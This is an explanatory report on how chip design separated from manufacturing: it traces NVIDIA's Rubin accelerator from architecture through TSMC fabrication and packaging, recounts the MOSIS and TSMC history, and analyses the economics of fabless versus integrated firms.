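# Chip designers without factories and chip makers with them: how the split arose and how it shapes competition in AI accelerators

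## How an AI accelerator is designed and made, and by whom

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Data centres use large numbers of these chips to train models and to answer users. Most of the companies that design them, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, own no chip factories. One manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the chips these four companies design.

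A fab is a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon. A fabless firm designs and sells chips but pays other companies to make them. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and a pure-play foundry, such as TSMC, sells no chips of its own. Intel and Samsung are integrated device manufacturers (IDMs) because they still design chips and make them in their own fabs.

Until the 1980s, almost every chip company both designed and manufactured its own chips. Once design and manufacturing had separated, engineers with a good idea no longer had to raise the money for a factory. It is unclear how much that helps a newcomer in AI accelerators today, because the newcomer still has to obtain factory capacity, memory, software and customers, and some of these may now be as hard to get as a factory once was. They are needed at different points in production, so this section follows one chip,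 NVIDIA's current accelerator, Rubin, through the whole process. Rubin is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip that was first made for video games and turned out to suit AI because it has thousands of small processors working in parallel.

### From architecture to tape-out

Work on a chip starts with its architecture, the decisions about what it should contain and how data should move through it. NVIDIA says its Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors and 224 clusters of processors. Many architectural choices follow from how AI models work. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time and has to fetch its stored numbers from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits the whole chip. NVIDIA's engineers gave Rubin up to 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 2.8 times as much as its predecessor, Blackwell. They also doubled the amount of data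 the matrix units take in along one dimension, so a multiplication that took four passes on Blackwell can take two.

To turn the plan into a circuit, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates that description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. Other programs check whether the circuit computes the right answers, whether signals arrive in time and whether the layout obeys the foundry's rules. Checking takes up much of the work because nobody can rewire a chip once it is made. Synopsys, an American company, is one of the main sellers of EDA software.

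The foundry's rules are specific to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, one of its 3nm processes. "3nm" is only a name, though such figures once measured part of the transistor. A layout for one foundry's node will not work at another foundry, so moving the chip means redoing most of the physical design. A fabless firm is therefore largely committed to a manufacturer well before the first wafer is made.

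Most chip designers license some ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or the circuitry for a standard connection to the rest of the computer. Arm, a British company, is the best-known licensor. The Vera processor that accompanies Rubin has 88 custom Arm cores, according to TechSpot. "Custom" means that NVIDIA designed the cores itself to run software written for Arm processors; a smaller firm would more likely license a finished core from Arm. A company that has an architecture but too few circuit engineers can also hire a design-service firm to turn the architecture into a manufacturable chip and manage its production. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Broadcom does this for Google's accelerators, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's.

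Tape-out is the step in which the designer sends the finished design to the foundry. The name comes from the magnetic tape that once carried designs, which are now sent as files. A mistake found after tape-out can require a new set of masks and delay the chip by months. Jon Peddie Research, a graphics analyst firm, reported that Rubin had taped out and entered fabrication at TSMC, with wide availability planned for late 2026.

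### From masks to tested chips

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Lithography machines, the most advanced of which come from the Dutch company ASML, use light to print each pattern on the wafer. The features are so fine that the light blurs them, so software has to distort the pattern on the mask to make it print correctly. This takes a lot of computing, which TSMC does on GPUs. NVIDIA, which sells the software, says GPUs improve cost or time by 20 to 50% over ordinary processors. Leading foundries make most of their advanced masks themselves, while specialists such as the American firm Photronics sell masks to chipmakers.

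A fab's main work is processing wafers, which are discs of silicon, 300 millimetres across at a modern fab. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the process for each layer over a period of months. TSMC started volume production of the Rubin generation early in 2026, according to Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm.

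The lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that a chip starts from. NVIDIA wanted more circuitry than would fit on one die, so Rubin consists of two, with a fast link between them. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* estimates that each die is about 800 square millimetres.

Dies this large are hard to make well. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, falls steeply with area. In the simplest model, defects land at random, and a die of area A has none with probability e^(−AD), where D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 0.1 per square centimetre. Then 90% of one-square-centimetre dies would have no defects, but only 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies would. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of Rubin's size, so about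 29 would be free of defects. Actual output is usually better than this model suggests, because designers include spare units and switch off faulty ones. But the designer of a big chip still depends heavily on the foundry's experience with the node, because experience lowers D.

Testers test each die with fine probes before the wafer is cut. The foundry can do this, or a specialist such as King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), one of the Taiwanese partners NVIDIA names for Rubin. The designer then examines the first samples of a new design at greater length. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Wccftech reported that the six chips of the Rubin platform were back from the fabs and being tested in NVIDIA's laboratories.

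### Memory, packaging and assembly

A Rubin die has very little room to store a model, so the model is held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data quickly. Rubin carries up to 288 gigabytes in stacks twelve chips high. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as the company's memory suppliers. All three design memory and make it in their own fabs. A fabless firm's accelerator therefore still depends on integrated manufacturers for its most expensive component.

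Packaging used to mean little more than sealing a chip in a case with metal pins. Advanced packaging places processor and memory chips close together in one package and connects them with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. In CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's main version for accelerators, the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of wiring. That layer sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board from a supplier such as Kinsus. Outside specialists such as Taiwan's SPIL also do packaging work. According to Notebookcheck, Rubin's package covers about four times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell.

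Such a package works only if every die and memory stack is attached successfully. Rubin has two dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments succeeded 99% of the time, nearly one package in ten would still fail, wasting good silicon and expensive memory.

Packaging can also happen far from the fab. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the first American-made GB300 chips, from the generation before Rubin, still had to be flown from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. So a new fab in another country does not by itself give a designer another source of finished accelerators.

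In the last stage, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) mount the packaged GPUs on boards, fit the boards into trays and fit the trays into racks. One Rubin rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors by NVIDIA's count, along with networking chips. NVIDIA says its engineers removed the cables, fans and hoses from the trays to speed up assembly. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that suppliers in more than 350 factories across 30 countries help build the systems. By 17 November, the company had reported that the rack had shipped.

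### What it costs, and when

Building a fab, designing an AI accelerator and making each additional chip involve very different costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of a fab for cutting-edge chips at tens of billions of dollars, and adds that the know-how needed to reach a viable yield is also hard to copy. When Blackwell launched, NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang put the cost of the company's modern GPU architectures and designs at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That sum covers more than one chip, so it indicates the scale on which the market leader works but is a poor guide to what a start-up would spend on a single, simpler accelerator. NVIDIA had about 31,000 people in research and development at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, and says more than half of its engineers work on software.

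Making one more unit costs very little by comparison. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of this Blackwell GPU's cost to HBM and $1,100 to advanced packaging. The processor dies, the part that NVIDIA designs, account for less than 15%, or under $960. The rest covers failed packages and the module's other parts. The estimate excludes the server. NVIDIA does not publish these figures, so Epoch AI relied on press reports, analysts' numbers and teardowns. An analyst at Raymond James had earlier estimated the cost at about $6,000. Epoch AI also estimates NVIDIA's gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a selling price of around $32,000.

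Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while the share spent on processor dies stayed near 13 or 14%.

Foundries and chip designers both have to spend heavily before they have anything to sell. A foundry has to put up the building, install the machines and tune them until enough chips work before it can deliver a wafer that a customer will pay for. A designer has to pay for engineers, software licences, masks and test runs before it has a working chip, and if the chip disappoints, most of that money is lost. High volume makes such spending bearable by spreading it over more chips. A $10 billion design effort adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip if 100,000 are made, but only $2,000 if five million are made.

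NVIDIA is at the comfortable end of that range. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion and its gross margin was 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. Its total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion.

A foundry's main benefit to a fabless firm is that it recovers the cost of its fabs through the price of each wafer. NVIDIA pays less than $1,000 per GPU for the use of a factory worth tens of billions of dollars. But when supply is tight, NVIDIA places orders that it cannot cancel, pays premiums and puts down deposits to reserve future capacity, according to its annual report. A designer therefore still has to spend early some of the money it saves by not building a fab.

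### Two meanings of "vertical integration"

A company is vertically integrated when it carries out a stage of production itself that it could have bought from another company. In the chip business, the term can mean either that a chip designer owns a fab or that a company running large numbers of computers designs the chips in them, and people often confuse the two. Carpinelli and colleagues call Google and Meta vertically integrated, which is correct in the second sense, but neither company owns a fab.

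| Company | Makes its own chip designs in its own fabs? | Designs chips for its own computers or devices? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | No; TSMC and Samsung make its wafers | To a small extent; it runs some supercomputers but sells most of its chips |
| Google | No; it works with Broadcom and relies on TSMC | Yes, for its data centres |
| Intel | Yes, though it also buys some manufacturing from TSMC | No; its business is selling chips to others |
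| Samsung | Yes, for both memory and processors | Yes for its phones, but it is not a major designer of AI accelerators |
| TSMC | No; it owns fabs but has no chip designs of its own to sell | No |

Samsung is the hardest company to classify, as its dealings with NVIDIA show. It supplies HBM4 for Rubin systems and, as a foundry, makes NVIDIA's Groq 3, a separate chip for running AI models, according to TrendForce's *Key GTC Takeaways*. NVIDIA also lists Samsung as a competitor in chips for cars and other devices. NVIDIA has expanded well beyond chips, into networking, software and the design of whole racks, without owning a fab. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the rack, and increasingly a group of racks, as the unit NVIDIA now sells.

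The two kinds of integration, owning a fab and designing chips for one's own data centres, solve different problems. A company with its own fab decides whose chips to make first, but it has to find enough work to keep the fab busy. Google designs chips for its own data centres, so each new chip has a guaranteed customer, but Google still has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC, as NVIDIA does.

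## MOSIS and TSMC: how chip design was separated from manufacturing

*Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2020) describes the American chip industry of the 1970s as a group of large integrated firms, each with design files that only its own production line could read. Every line also has design rules, which set the minimum width of a wire, the minimum gap between two wires and how far one layer must overlap another. A designer who breaks them risks short circuits and broken connections. Manufacturers kept their rules secret, so outsiders did not know what to draw. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), later recalled that the rules were all much alike but that nobody would share them.

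Engineers drew chip layouts by hand. In 1968 Mead set out to make a chip himself to understand the process, and on a visit to Intel he found people cutting plastic film with craft knives. *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's* (Hutcheson, 2017) adds that designers had to hold the chip's logic in their heads while they cut. Drawing layouts by hand could not continue, because manufacturers were shrinking transistors so quickly that the number on a chip kept doubling. In a 1976 report for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, Mead and two colleagues warned that design would become the bottleneck.

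DARPA was receptive because the armed forces increasingly depended on electronics, and defence officials wanted designs that several suppliers could make, so that they could still get a part after one company stopped making it.

### A design method for people without a fab

Mead had been teaching chip design at Caltech since 1971 and had noticed that students with no background in transistor physics could finish ambitious projects. In 1976 he began working with Lynn Conway, a computer architect at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), to develop a chip design method for people who knew what a computer should do but not how a factory worked.

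Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, dates her scalable design rules to the spring of 1977. The rules give every width and distance as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), instead of in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A wire drawn 3λ wide is 7.5 microns wide on a manufacturing line where λ is 2.5 microns. When the manufacturer improves the line and λ falls to 1 micron, the same drawing gives a 3-micron wire without being redrawn. Rules loose enough for many fabs do not make full use of any one fab's capabilities. Douglas Fairbairn, who worked on the method at PARC, told Kuan and West that the group accepted this drawback so that more than one fab could make its chips.

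The fab also has to read the drawing. A company called Calma owned the leading file format and refused to share it with Caltech, so the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland and his colleagues there wrote an open one, the Caltech Intermediate Form (CIF). A CIF file is plain text that names a layer, such as metal, and lists the length, width and position of each box to draw on it. Anyone could write a program to produce such a file or convert it into instructions for a mask-making machine. Chip designers used the format for three decades.

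Cost was the remaining obstacle. Masks and wafers for a single prototype cost about $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months, according to *The MPC Adventures* (Conway, 1982). But a set of masks costs much the same whether it carries one design or forty, so the Caltech group merged many students' small designs into one large layout, made one set of masks and cut the finished wafers apart.

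Conway tried the whole procedure on a class at MIT in the autumn of 1978. The students spent seven weeks in lectures and seven designing chips. Conway then sent their 19 projects over the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, to her colleagues across the country at PARC. A mask company and a Hewlett-Packard laboratory manufactured the chips. Several worked, and the failures revealed constraints missing from the draft textbook.

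A year later Conway offered the same service to about a dozen universities. In this trial, known as MPC79, 124 designers sent in 82 projects. (Kuan and West give 124 as the number of designs, but in Conway's own account it is the number of people.) Her team combined the projects into 12 chip layouts on two sets of masks, and shipped packaged chips 29 days after the deadline. Each project cost a few hundred dollars. One was a prototype of the Geometry Engine, a graphics chip by Jim Clark of Stanford, who went on to found the computer maker Silicon Graphics.

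The designers in MPC79 had sent off a file and received a chip without ever dealing with the fab. Few people in the industry would have thought this possible five years earlier. Mead and Conway's textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, had come out that September (VLSI, or very large-scale integration, was the term for chips with very many transistors). About 12 universities taught the method in the 1979–80 academic year, and more than 80 did the next year.

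### MOSIS, a broker for factory time

A second run in the spring of 1980 brought PARC 171 projects, far more than the corporate laboratory wanted to handle as a favour to universities. DARPA agreed to pay for a permanent service, which the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California opened in early 1981 as MOSIS, short for MOS Implementation Service. MOS stands for metal-oxide-semiconductor, the type of transistor on the chips.

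MOSIS owned no fab. It bought spare manufacturing capacity from companies and divided it among people who each needed very little. The Good Science Project, an American science-policy group, describes the procedure in its history of the service. A researcher emailed a CIF file to MOSIS, where software checked it against the published rules, combined it with other designs and converted the result for the mask makers. The staff took the finished masks to a fab, then cut up the wafers, packaged the chips and posted them. They kept records of each manufacturer's defect rate and ordered enough copies of every design to give its owner a 90% chance of getting at least one that worked. At a yield of 50%, that takes four copies, since all four would fail only about 6% of the time.

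An average chip cost a researcher 5 to 10% of the price of a whole wafer, and by 1988 a small one could cost as little as $258. MOSIS also protected the secrets of both designers and manufacturers. Only its staff held the electronic version of a design, and manufacturers came to trust them with information about their processes.

Some chip companies resented MOSIS. Texas Instruments, Intel and IBM had to pay for manufacturing that university researchers got free, and some of those researchers hoped to start competing firms. Some officials objected that letting commercial users buy at cost subsidized them. Very few customers were commercial, however, since DARPA, the rest of the Defense Department or the National Science Foundation funded 98% of them. The quantities were also small, at 258 wafers in 1981 and 1,790 in 1985. MOSIS was a good way to get a few prototypes, but a company with a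 chip to sell needed thousands of wafers delivered on time for years.

### The trouble with spare capacity

Integrated manufacturers were the obvious suppliers for companies that had no fabs. A survey of new chip companies in 1983 found that all of them designed and made their own chips, and that many also made some chips for other companies. A few start-ups built their business on such arrangements. Yeung, Huang and Xing, in *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?*, credit Xilinx with pioneering the fabless model. Xilinx began in 1984, and Seiko Epson of Japan made its chips from 1985. Xilinx later added AMD, which still had fabs, as a supplier.

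An integrated firm earned far more from its own chips than from making someone else's, so it took outside work during a slump and dropped it when the market recovered. A fabless firm was therefore most likely to lose its supply when its own customers wanted to buy more.

The manufacturer was often also a competitor. To have a chip made, a start-up had to hand over the complete design, and Hutcheson reports that some manufacturers got a reputation for copying their customers' chips and selling the copies. According to Kuan and West, others believed they owned whatever they made and asked for rights to the design.

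Mead and George Lewicki, who helped run MOSIS, predicted in 1982 that specialised foundries were inevitable and that even firms with large fabs would use them. But Mead found Silicon Valley's chip companies uninterested. His doctoral student Marina Chen, who came from Taiwan, heard him complain about this so often that she wrote to an official at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). ITRI invited them both to Taiwan in the winter of 1981–82, and Mead told Kuan and West that this was the first receptive audience he had found for the idea.

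### TSMC and its promise to customers

Taiwan had been trying to build a chip industry since 1975, when it licensed technology from the American company RCA. In 1985 Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) hired Morris Chang as its president. Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, where he had run its semiconductor business. A few weeks after he arrived, K. T. Li, a government minister, asked him to start a chip company and gave him a few days to prepare a plan.

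Chang called a pure-play foundry, which only manufactures chips, "the least evil choice" in *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, recorded in 2007 for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. He thought Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, and that its one possible strength was manufacturing. A foundry would not need to design anything, would find selling simpler and would avoid most patent disputes, which at the time were mainly about circuits. He had also read Mead, who had shown that design could be done separately from manufacturing, though Mead had not proposed a company that only manufactured.

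Such a company had hardly anyone to sell to, because there were very few fabless firms. Integrated firms would place orders only when they were short of capacity and withdraw them once they had built more, or they would hand over products on which they were losing money. But at Texas Instruments and later at General Instrument, Chang had known many designers who wanted to start their own companies and could not raise the money for a fab. SemiWiki, a trade site, puts the cost of starting a chip company in the mid-1980s at $5 million to $10 million without manufacturing and $50 million to $100 million with it. Chang thought that if a foundry saved them the difference, those designers would leave their jobs and become its customers.

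Most private investors were reluctant to fund TSMC, according to Chang's account in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), a public conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. The company needed $220 million. Taiwan's government put in 48% and the Dutch electronics company Philips 27%. About a dozen Taiwanese investors supplied the remaining quarter, but Chang said he had convinced only two or three of them and the government had coerced the rest. When the largest of these investors, who was due to take 5%, tried to reduce his share, the premier telephoned to ask whether he did not support government policy.

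TSMC opened in February 1987. Yeung and colleagues trace its business model to Orbit Semiconductor, a small Californian foundry set up in 1985. TSMC began with a leased production line that could process 6,615 wafers a year and make features 2.5 to 3 microns across. Chang estimated that this technology was two and a half generations behind the leaders.

TSMC could promise never to compete with its customers. Because it sold no chips of its own, it had no products to put first in a boom and nothing to gain by copying a customer's design. Chang built the company's routines around this promise. He said he judged fab managers by the number of customer complaints and did not keep separate profit accounts for each fab. The promise resolved the conflict between a chip designer and its supplier, but the foundry's customers still competed with one another for the same wafers.

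TSMC's first four years were "touch and go", in Chang's words, and it lost money in 1987 and again in 1990. Its main customers were integrated firms, including Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola, which gave it their leftover orders but also taught it a good deal about quality control. The few fabless firms mostly used Japanese manufacturers, because they depended on a foundry for everything they sold and did not yet trust a newcomer with old technology. From about 1991, the number of fabless firms rose sharply, and TSMC grew by an average of more than 50% a year for the rest of the decade. Huang, who started NVIDIA in 1993, recalled that TSMC's local office did not return his call.

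Chang acknowledged that he had hoped for a fabless industry but had not foreseen it. By his own account, several dozen fabless firms were already getting by on Japanese and American capacity, so his claim that the fabless firms of the early 1990s would not have started without TSMC is too strong. TSMC gave fabless firms a supplier that would still want their business in a boom, which made them much more attractive to investors.

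### The wafer shortage of 1993 to 1995

A worldwide boom in demand for chips began in 1993 and filled the fabs, leaving design firms short of wafers. Asian governments, particularly those of Taiwan and Singapore, declined to subsidise another round of fab construction, so the fabless firms had to pay for much of it.

Design firms responded to the shortage in different ways. Some bought a fab, and others invested in joint ventures with manufacturers in return for a share of the output. Several built close long-term relationships with a supplier, and some kept buying wafers at the market price. A statistical analysis of the choices American design firms made in 1994 and 1995 found that larger firms were more likely to move into manufacturing and that firms spending a high share of their revenue on research were less likely to. Being near Silicon Valley made no difference. The result for size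 makes sense if money was the obstacle, because small firms could not afford to invest in manufacturing. However, the analysis covers only two boom years and does not show whether the firms that invested in fabs later benefited.

Seven years after TSMC opened, some designers were again paying for factories, though only for part of one and only when supply was tight. Access to capacity once more depended on how much capital a firm had.

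Some of TSMC's competitors regularly formed joint ventures in which a customer might pay 15 or 20% of the cost of a fab and receive that share of its capacity. Chang thought this a bad bargain for both sides, and in his conversation with Huang he used NVIDIA as the example. NVIDIA's sales had grown about fivefold in one year. If it had owned 20% of a fab, it would have outgrown its share within months, while partners with shrinking sales would have held capacity they could not use. TSMC preferred to own its fabs outright, put its profits into building more, and move capacity from shrinking customers to growing ones. It also ran the same process in several fabs, so a large customer could use more than one at a time.

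Chang's argument is strongest when some customers need more wafers while others need fewer, and weakest in a general boom like that of 1993. Suppose five customers each own a fifth of a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month, so each is entitled to 2,000. If one needs 4,000, another needs none and the other three need 2,000 each, the first is 2,000 wafers short while the same amount of capacity stands idle, unless the owners can agree on a trade. A foundry that controls the whole fab can supply everyone. But if all five need 3,000 wafers, no arrangement can meet the demand. The joint owners are then at least sure of their 2,000 each, whereas a foundry decides how much each customer gets. Chang was talking to his most successful customer, and a firm with steady sales might reasonably have preferred the guarantee.

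### From 4% of revenue to half of chip sales

Fabless firms' share of industry revenue grew slowly at first. Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, in *Semiconductors*, put it at just under 4% in 1994 and more than 15% in 2004. By 2002 there were at least 640 fabless firms, 475 of them in the United States. Yeung and colleagues put the share at about a third in 2020.

More recent figures cover only integrated-circuit sales. They exclude products such as sensors and single transistors, which mostly come from integrated manufacturers, so the fabless share is higher. EMSNow's *Fabless Suppliers Hold Record 34.8% Share of Global IC Sales* reports the figures for 2003 to 2021 from the research firm IC Insights. Those for 2010 and 2024 come from TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025).

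| Year | Fabless share of all semiconductor revenue | Fabless share of integrated-circuit sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | just under 4% | |
| 2000 | 7.6% | |
| 2003 | | 14% |
| 2004 | over 15% | |
| 2010 | 21.0% | 24% |
| 2015 | 25.3% | |
| 2018 | 20.1% | 25.8% |
| 2019 | | 29.9% |
| 2020 | 32.8% | |
| 2021 | | 34.8% |
| 2024 | | 50% |

The fabless share dipped in 2018 mainly because memory prices soared in 2017 and 2018. Fabless firms sell almost no memory, so the higher prices raised only the integrated manufacturers' revenue. The fabless share jumped back when the memory market collapsed in 2019. Over the longer period from 2011 to 2021, fabless firms' sales still grew faster, rising by about 170% compared with 63% for integrated firms.

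After 2021 the share rose much faster than forecasters expected. IC Insights had predicted that it would reach the high 30s in percent within five years, but it reached half within three. TechInsights expects it to be 50 to 55% over the next five years.

Sales of AI chips account for much of this, and one company makes most of those sales. TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of the ten largest fabless firms at $359.4 billion, of which NVIDIA took 57%. Quarterly figures from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, add up to about $792 billion in worldwide semiconductor sales that year. The ten firms' revenue therefore equaled about 45% of the world total, though the comparison is rough because NVIDIA's revenue includes networking equipment and whole systems. In 2024, when the fabless share reached half, only 32 of the 50 largest fabless firms increased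 their sales.

The figures up to the early 2000s coincide with a wave of new companies, so they are decent evidence that the split made entry easier. The jump since 2021 shows how much an established fabless firm can earn, but it is little evidence of whether a new one could get started.

### Public money, open rules and the price of a fab

Kuan and West credit the split mainly to public funding. They argue that an integrated firm would have helped its competitors by publishing its design rules, so companies had little reason to create an open interface between design and manufacturing. The Defense Department had a reason because, as a buyer, it wanted a choice of suppliers. They contrast this with the car industry, where manufacturers tried dividing cars into standard modules and then returned to integration.

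Kuan and West's history draws on interviews, oral histories and documents from one industry, and there is no chip industry that developed without DARPA to compare it with. DARPA also had no single plan for the industry's structure. Kuan and West note that for years it was also the largest funder of SEMATECH, a consortium of big integrated chipmakers.

The open rules and file format can also be overrated. Xilinx reached its agreement with Seiko Epson privately, as other commercial firms could, and Kuan and West themselves see CIF mainly as proof that design could be separated from manufacturing. Other formats opened up about a decade later without any comparable effect. Designers of leading-edge chips also lost the freedom to take one layout to several fabs. The more lasting effect was probably on the training of designers. By the 1982–83 academic year, 113 universities around the world taught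 Mead and Conway's method, and their graduates could design a chip without first spending years inside a chip company. Design software also mattered. Hutcheson counts it, along with unreliable suppliers and the cost of fabs, among the pressures that made TSMC possible.

Taiwanese policy contributed more directly to TSMC. Chang said that Philips was the only significant investor willing to come in, and that the government had to press the others. Without the state's 48% stake and the premier's telephone calls, TSMC probably could not have raised the money for a foundry of that size in 1987. But Li had asked for a semiconductor company of some kind, and it was Chang's idea that it should make only other companies' chips. Funding and the foundry model did not guarantee profits, either. Chang cited an analyst's calculation from about 2005 that TSMC had earned 110% of the total profits pure-play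 foundries had ever made, which means the others had lost money overall.

The rising price of fabs also encouraged the split. Estimates for the early years differ. Hutcheson puts a leading fab at just over $100 million around 1987, while Yeung and colleagues put it at $200 million in 1983 and $400 million in 1990. The price reached $3 billion by 2001 and well over $20 billion by the early 2020s. Xilinx, the largest fabless firm in 2000, had annual revenue of $1.7 billion that year, less than the price of one fab. American venture capitalists also preferred design firms, which needed less money and paid it back sooner. Macher and colleagues add that products were going out of date faster, so a fab serving a single company was more likely to sit partly unused than a foundry with many customers.

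The order of events suggests that the fabless industry began mostly because of DARPA and Taiwan, and that so many firms joined it after 1990 mostly because of the rising cost of fabs. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many observers expected rising costs to shrink the chip industry to a few large integrated companies. That forecast was reasonable, and it might well have come true without trained designers outside those companies and a foundry willing to serve them.

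The same costs have reduced the number of foundries. TSMC had 38% of the foundry market in 2000 and 54% in 2020, and in 2022 it made well over 85% of the most advanced chips, according to Yeung and colleagues.

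## Why some chip firms split and others stayed integrated: the economics and the tests

Some chip companies kept manufacturing even as fabs became more expensive. *Operating Efficiency in the Capital-Intensive Semiconductor Industry* (Qiao and Lu, 2024) tracked 470 chip companies from 1999 to 2018. The number of fabless firms rose from 68 in 1999 to 183 in 2013, then fell to 151 by 2018. The number of integrated manufacturers rose from 38 to 65 and then fell to 48, almost a fifth of the companies in 2018.

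Both fabless and integrated chip firms have lasted long enough to suggest that neither arrangement is simply better. Economists have three main explanations for why both survive, based on scale and pooled demand, transaction costs, and modularity. All three can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which companies will own fabs.

### Scale and pooled demand

A fab costs its owner nearly as much idle as busy. Suppose a company builds one for $20 billion, writes the cost off over five years at $4 billion a year, and can make 600,000 wafers a year in it. Suppose a designer needs one million large chips a year and gets about 37 good ones from each wafer. (This is more than the 29 flawless dies in the earlier calculation for Rubin because it includes dies that work with their faulty parts switched off.) The designer then needs about 27,000 wafers a year, under 5% of the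 fab's capacity.

| How full the fab is | Depreciation per wafer | Depreciation per good chip |
|---|---|---|
| Full | about $6,700 | about $180 |
| Half full | about $13,300 | about $360 |
| One million large chips a year and nothing else | about $148,000 | about $4,000 |

The designer would have to sell about 22 million large chips a year to fill the fab by itself. A much smaller fab would not solve the problem, because even a single wafer has to pass through the full set of machines. Qiao and Lu put the price of one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines at around $200 million or more.

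A chip company with its own fab has a cost advantage over fabless competitors only if it keeps the fab busy. Sceptics used to argue from this advantage that the fabless model could not last. A fabless firm pays its supplier's profit on top of the cost of the wafer, so a competitor that pays only the cost earns more at the same selling price and can raise capital more easily. Leaving out materials and labour for both, suppose a foundry runs full and charges $10,000 a wafer, 50% more than its depreciation per wafer. A company with an identical fab has lower costs than the foundry's customers only if it uses more than two-thirds of its capacity. In general, if the foundry's mark-up over depreciation is m, the company has to use more than 1/(1 + m) of its capacity.

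A foundry can keep its fab fuller than its customers could keep their own, because the customers' good and bad years partly cancel out. Suppose 20 designers each need 27,000 wafers in an average year, with a standard deviation of 30%, or 8,100 wafers. If each designer's demand varies independently, the standard deviation of their combined demand is 8,100 × √20, or about 36,000 wafers, which is under 7% of the 540,000 they need on average. A foundry with capacity for 600,000 wafers can then meet every order in about 95% of years while running at roughly 90% of capacity on average. To meet its own demand as reliably, a designer with its own fab would need capacity for about 40,000 wafers and would use only two-thirds of it on average.

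In practice, demand from different customers tends to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two of these designers is 0.5, the standard deviation of their combined demand rises to about 117,000 wafers, and the same foundry runs short in about three years out of ten. Designers of AI accelerators all depend on the same boom, so a foundry gains less from combining their orders than from combining them with orders for phone and laptop chips.

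### Transaction costs

Scale explains why one large fab makes chips for many companies, but not why the fab's owner has no chips of its own. An integrated manufacturer could fill its spare capacity with outside orders, and Qiao and Lu note that some rent it out even to competitors. Transaction costs, the costs of arranging and enforcing a deal with another company, help to explain why filling capacity this way is difficult.

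A designer may have several foundries to choose from before it signs a contract. But if it then spends, say, $300 million fitting a chip to one foundry's process, moving would mean spending much of that again and losing perhaps two years of sales. The foundry could therefore raise its price considerably without losing the order. The foundry is also exposed if it has bought machines that only this customer needs. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract reduces it but can't specify in advance who should pay for every kind of poor yield or late design change. When one company owns both the design team and the fab, a manager can settle such questions.

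Integration also has drawbacks. An in-house fab faces less pressure to improve because its customer is captive, and if it falls behind, the company's designers are stuck with it, as Intel's were during its manufacturing delays.

On this account, design and manufacturing should separate where each side's investment would still be useful with another partner. A fab that runs a common process meets this condition fairly well, because the foundry can give one customer's machine time to another, but a designer's layout fits only one foundry's process. The designer therefore bears more of the risk and has to trust that the foundry wants to keep its reputation and win the next order.

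### Modularity

Kuan and West treat interfaces as the condition that lets companies specialise and new ones enter. In chips, the interface began with the open design rules and file format of the late 1970s. Today it is the process design kit, a set of files in which a foundry describes how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. Designers can finish a chip without speaking to a process engineer if the kit covers everything that matters. When something is missing, a chip can pass every check and still run too slowly or use too much power, and engineers from the design firm and the foundry have to work out why.

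The interface became more useful as more products used the same manufacturing process. Many chips that once needed a special process can now be made with CMOS, the industry's most common one, and foundries caught up with the leading integrated producers in it. Qualcomm, whose mobile phone technology reached the market in 1995, expanded production quickly at foundries and became the largest fabless firm of its day. A common process also makes pooling possible, since customers can share a fab only if the same machines can make their chips.

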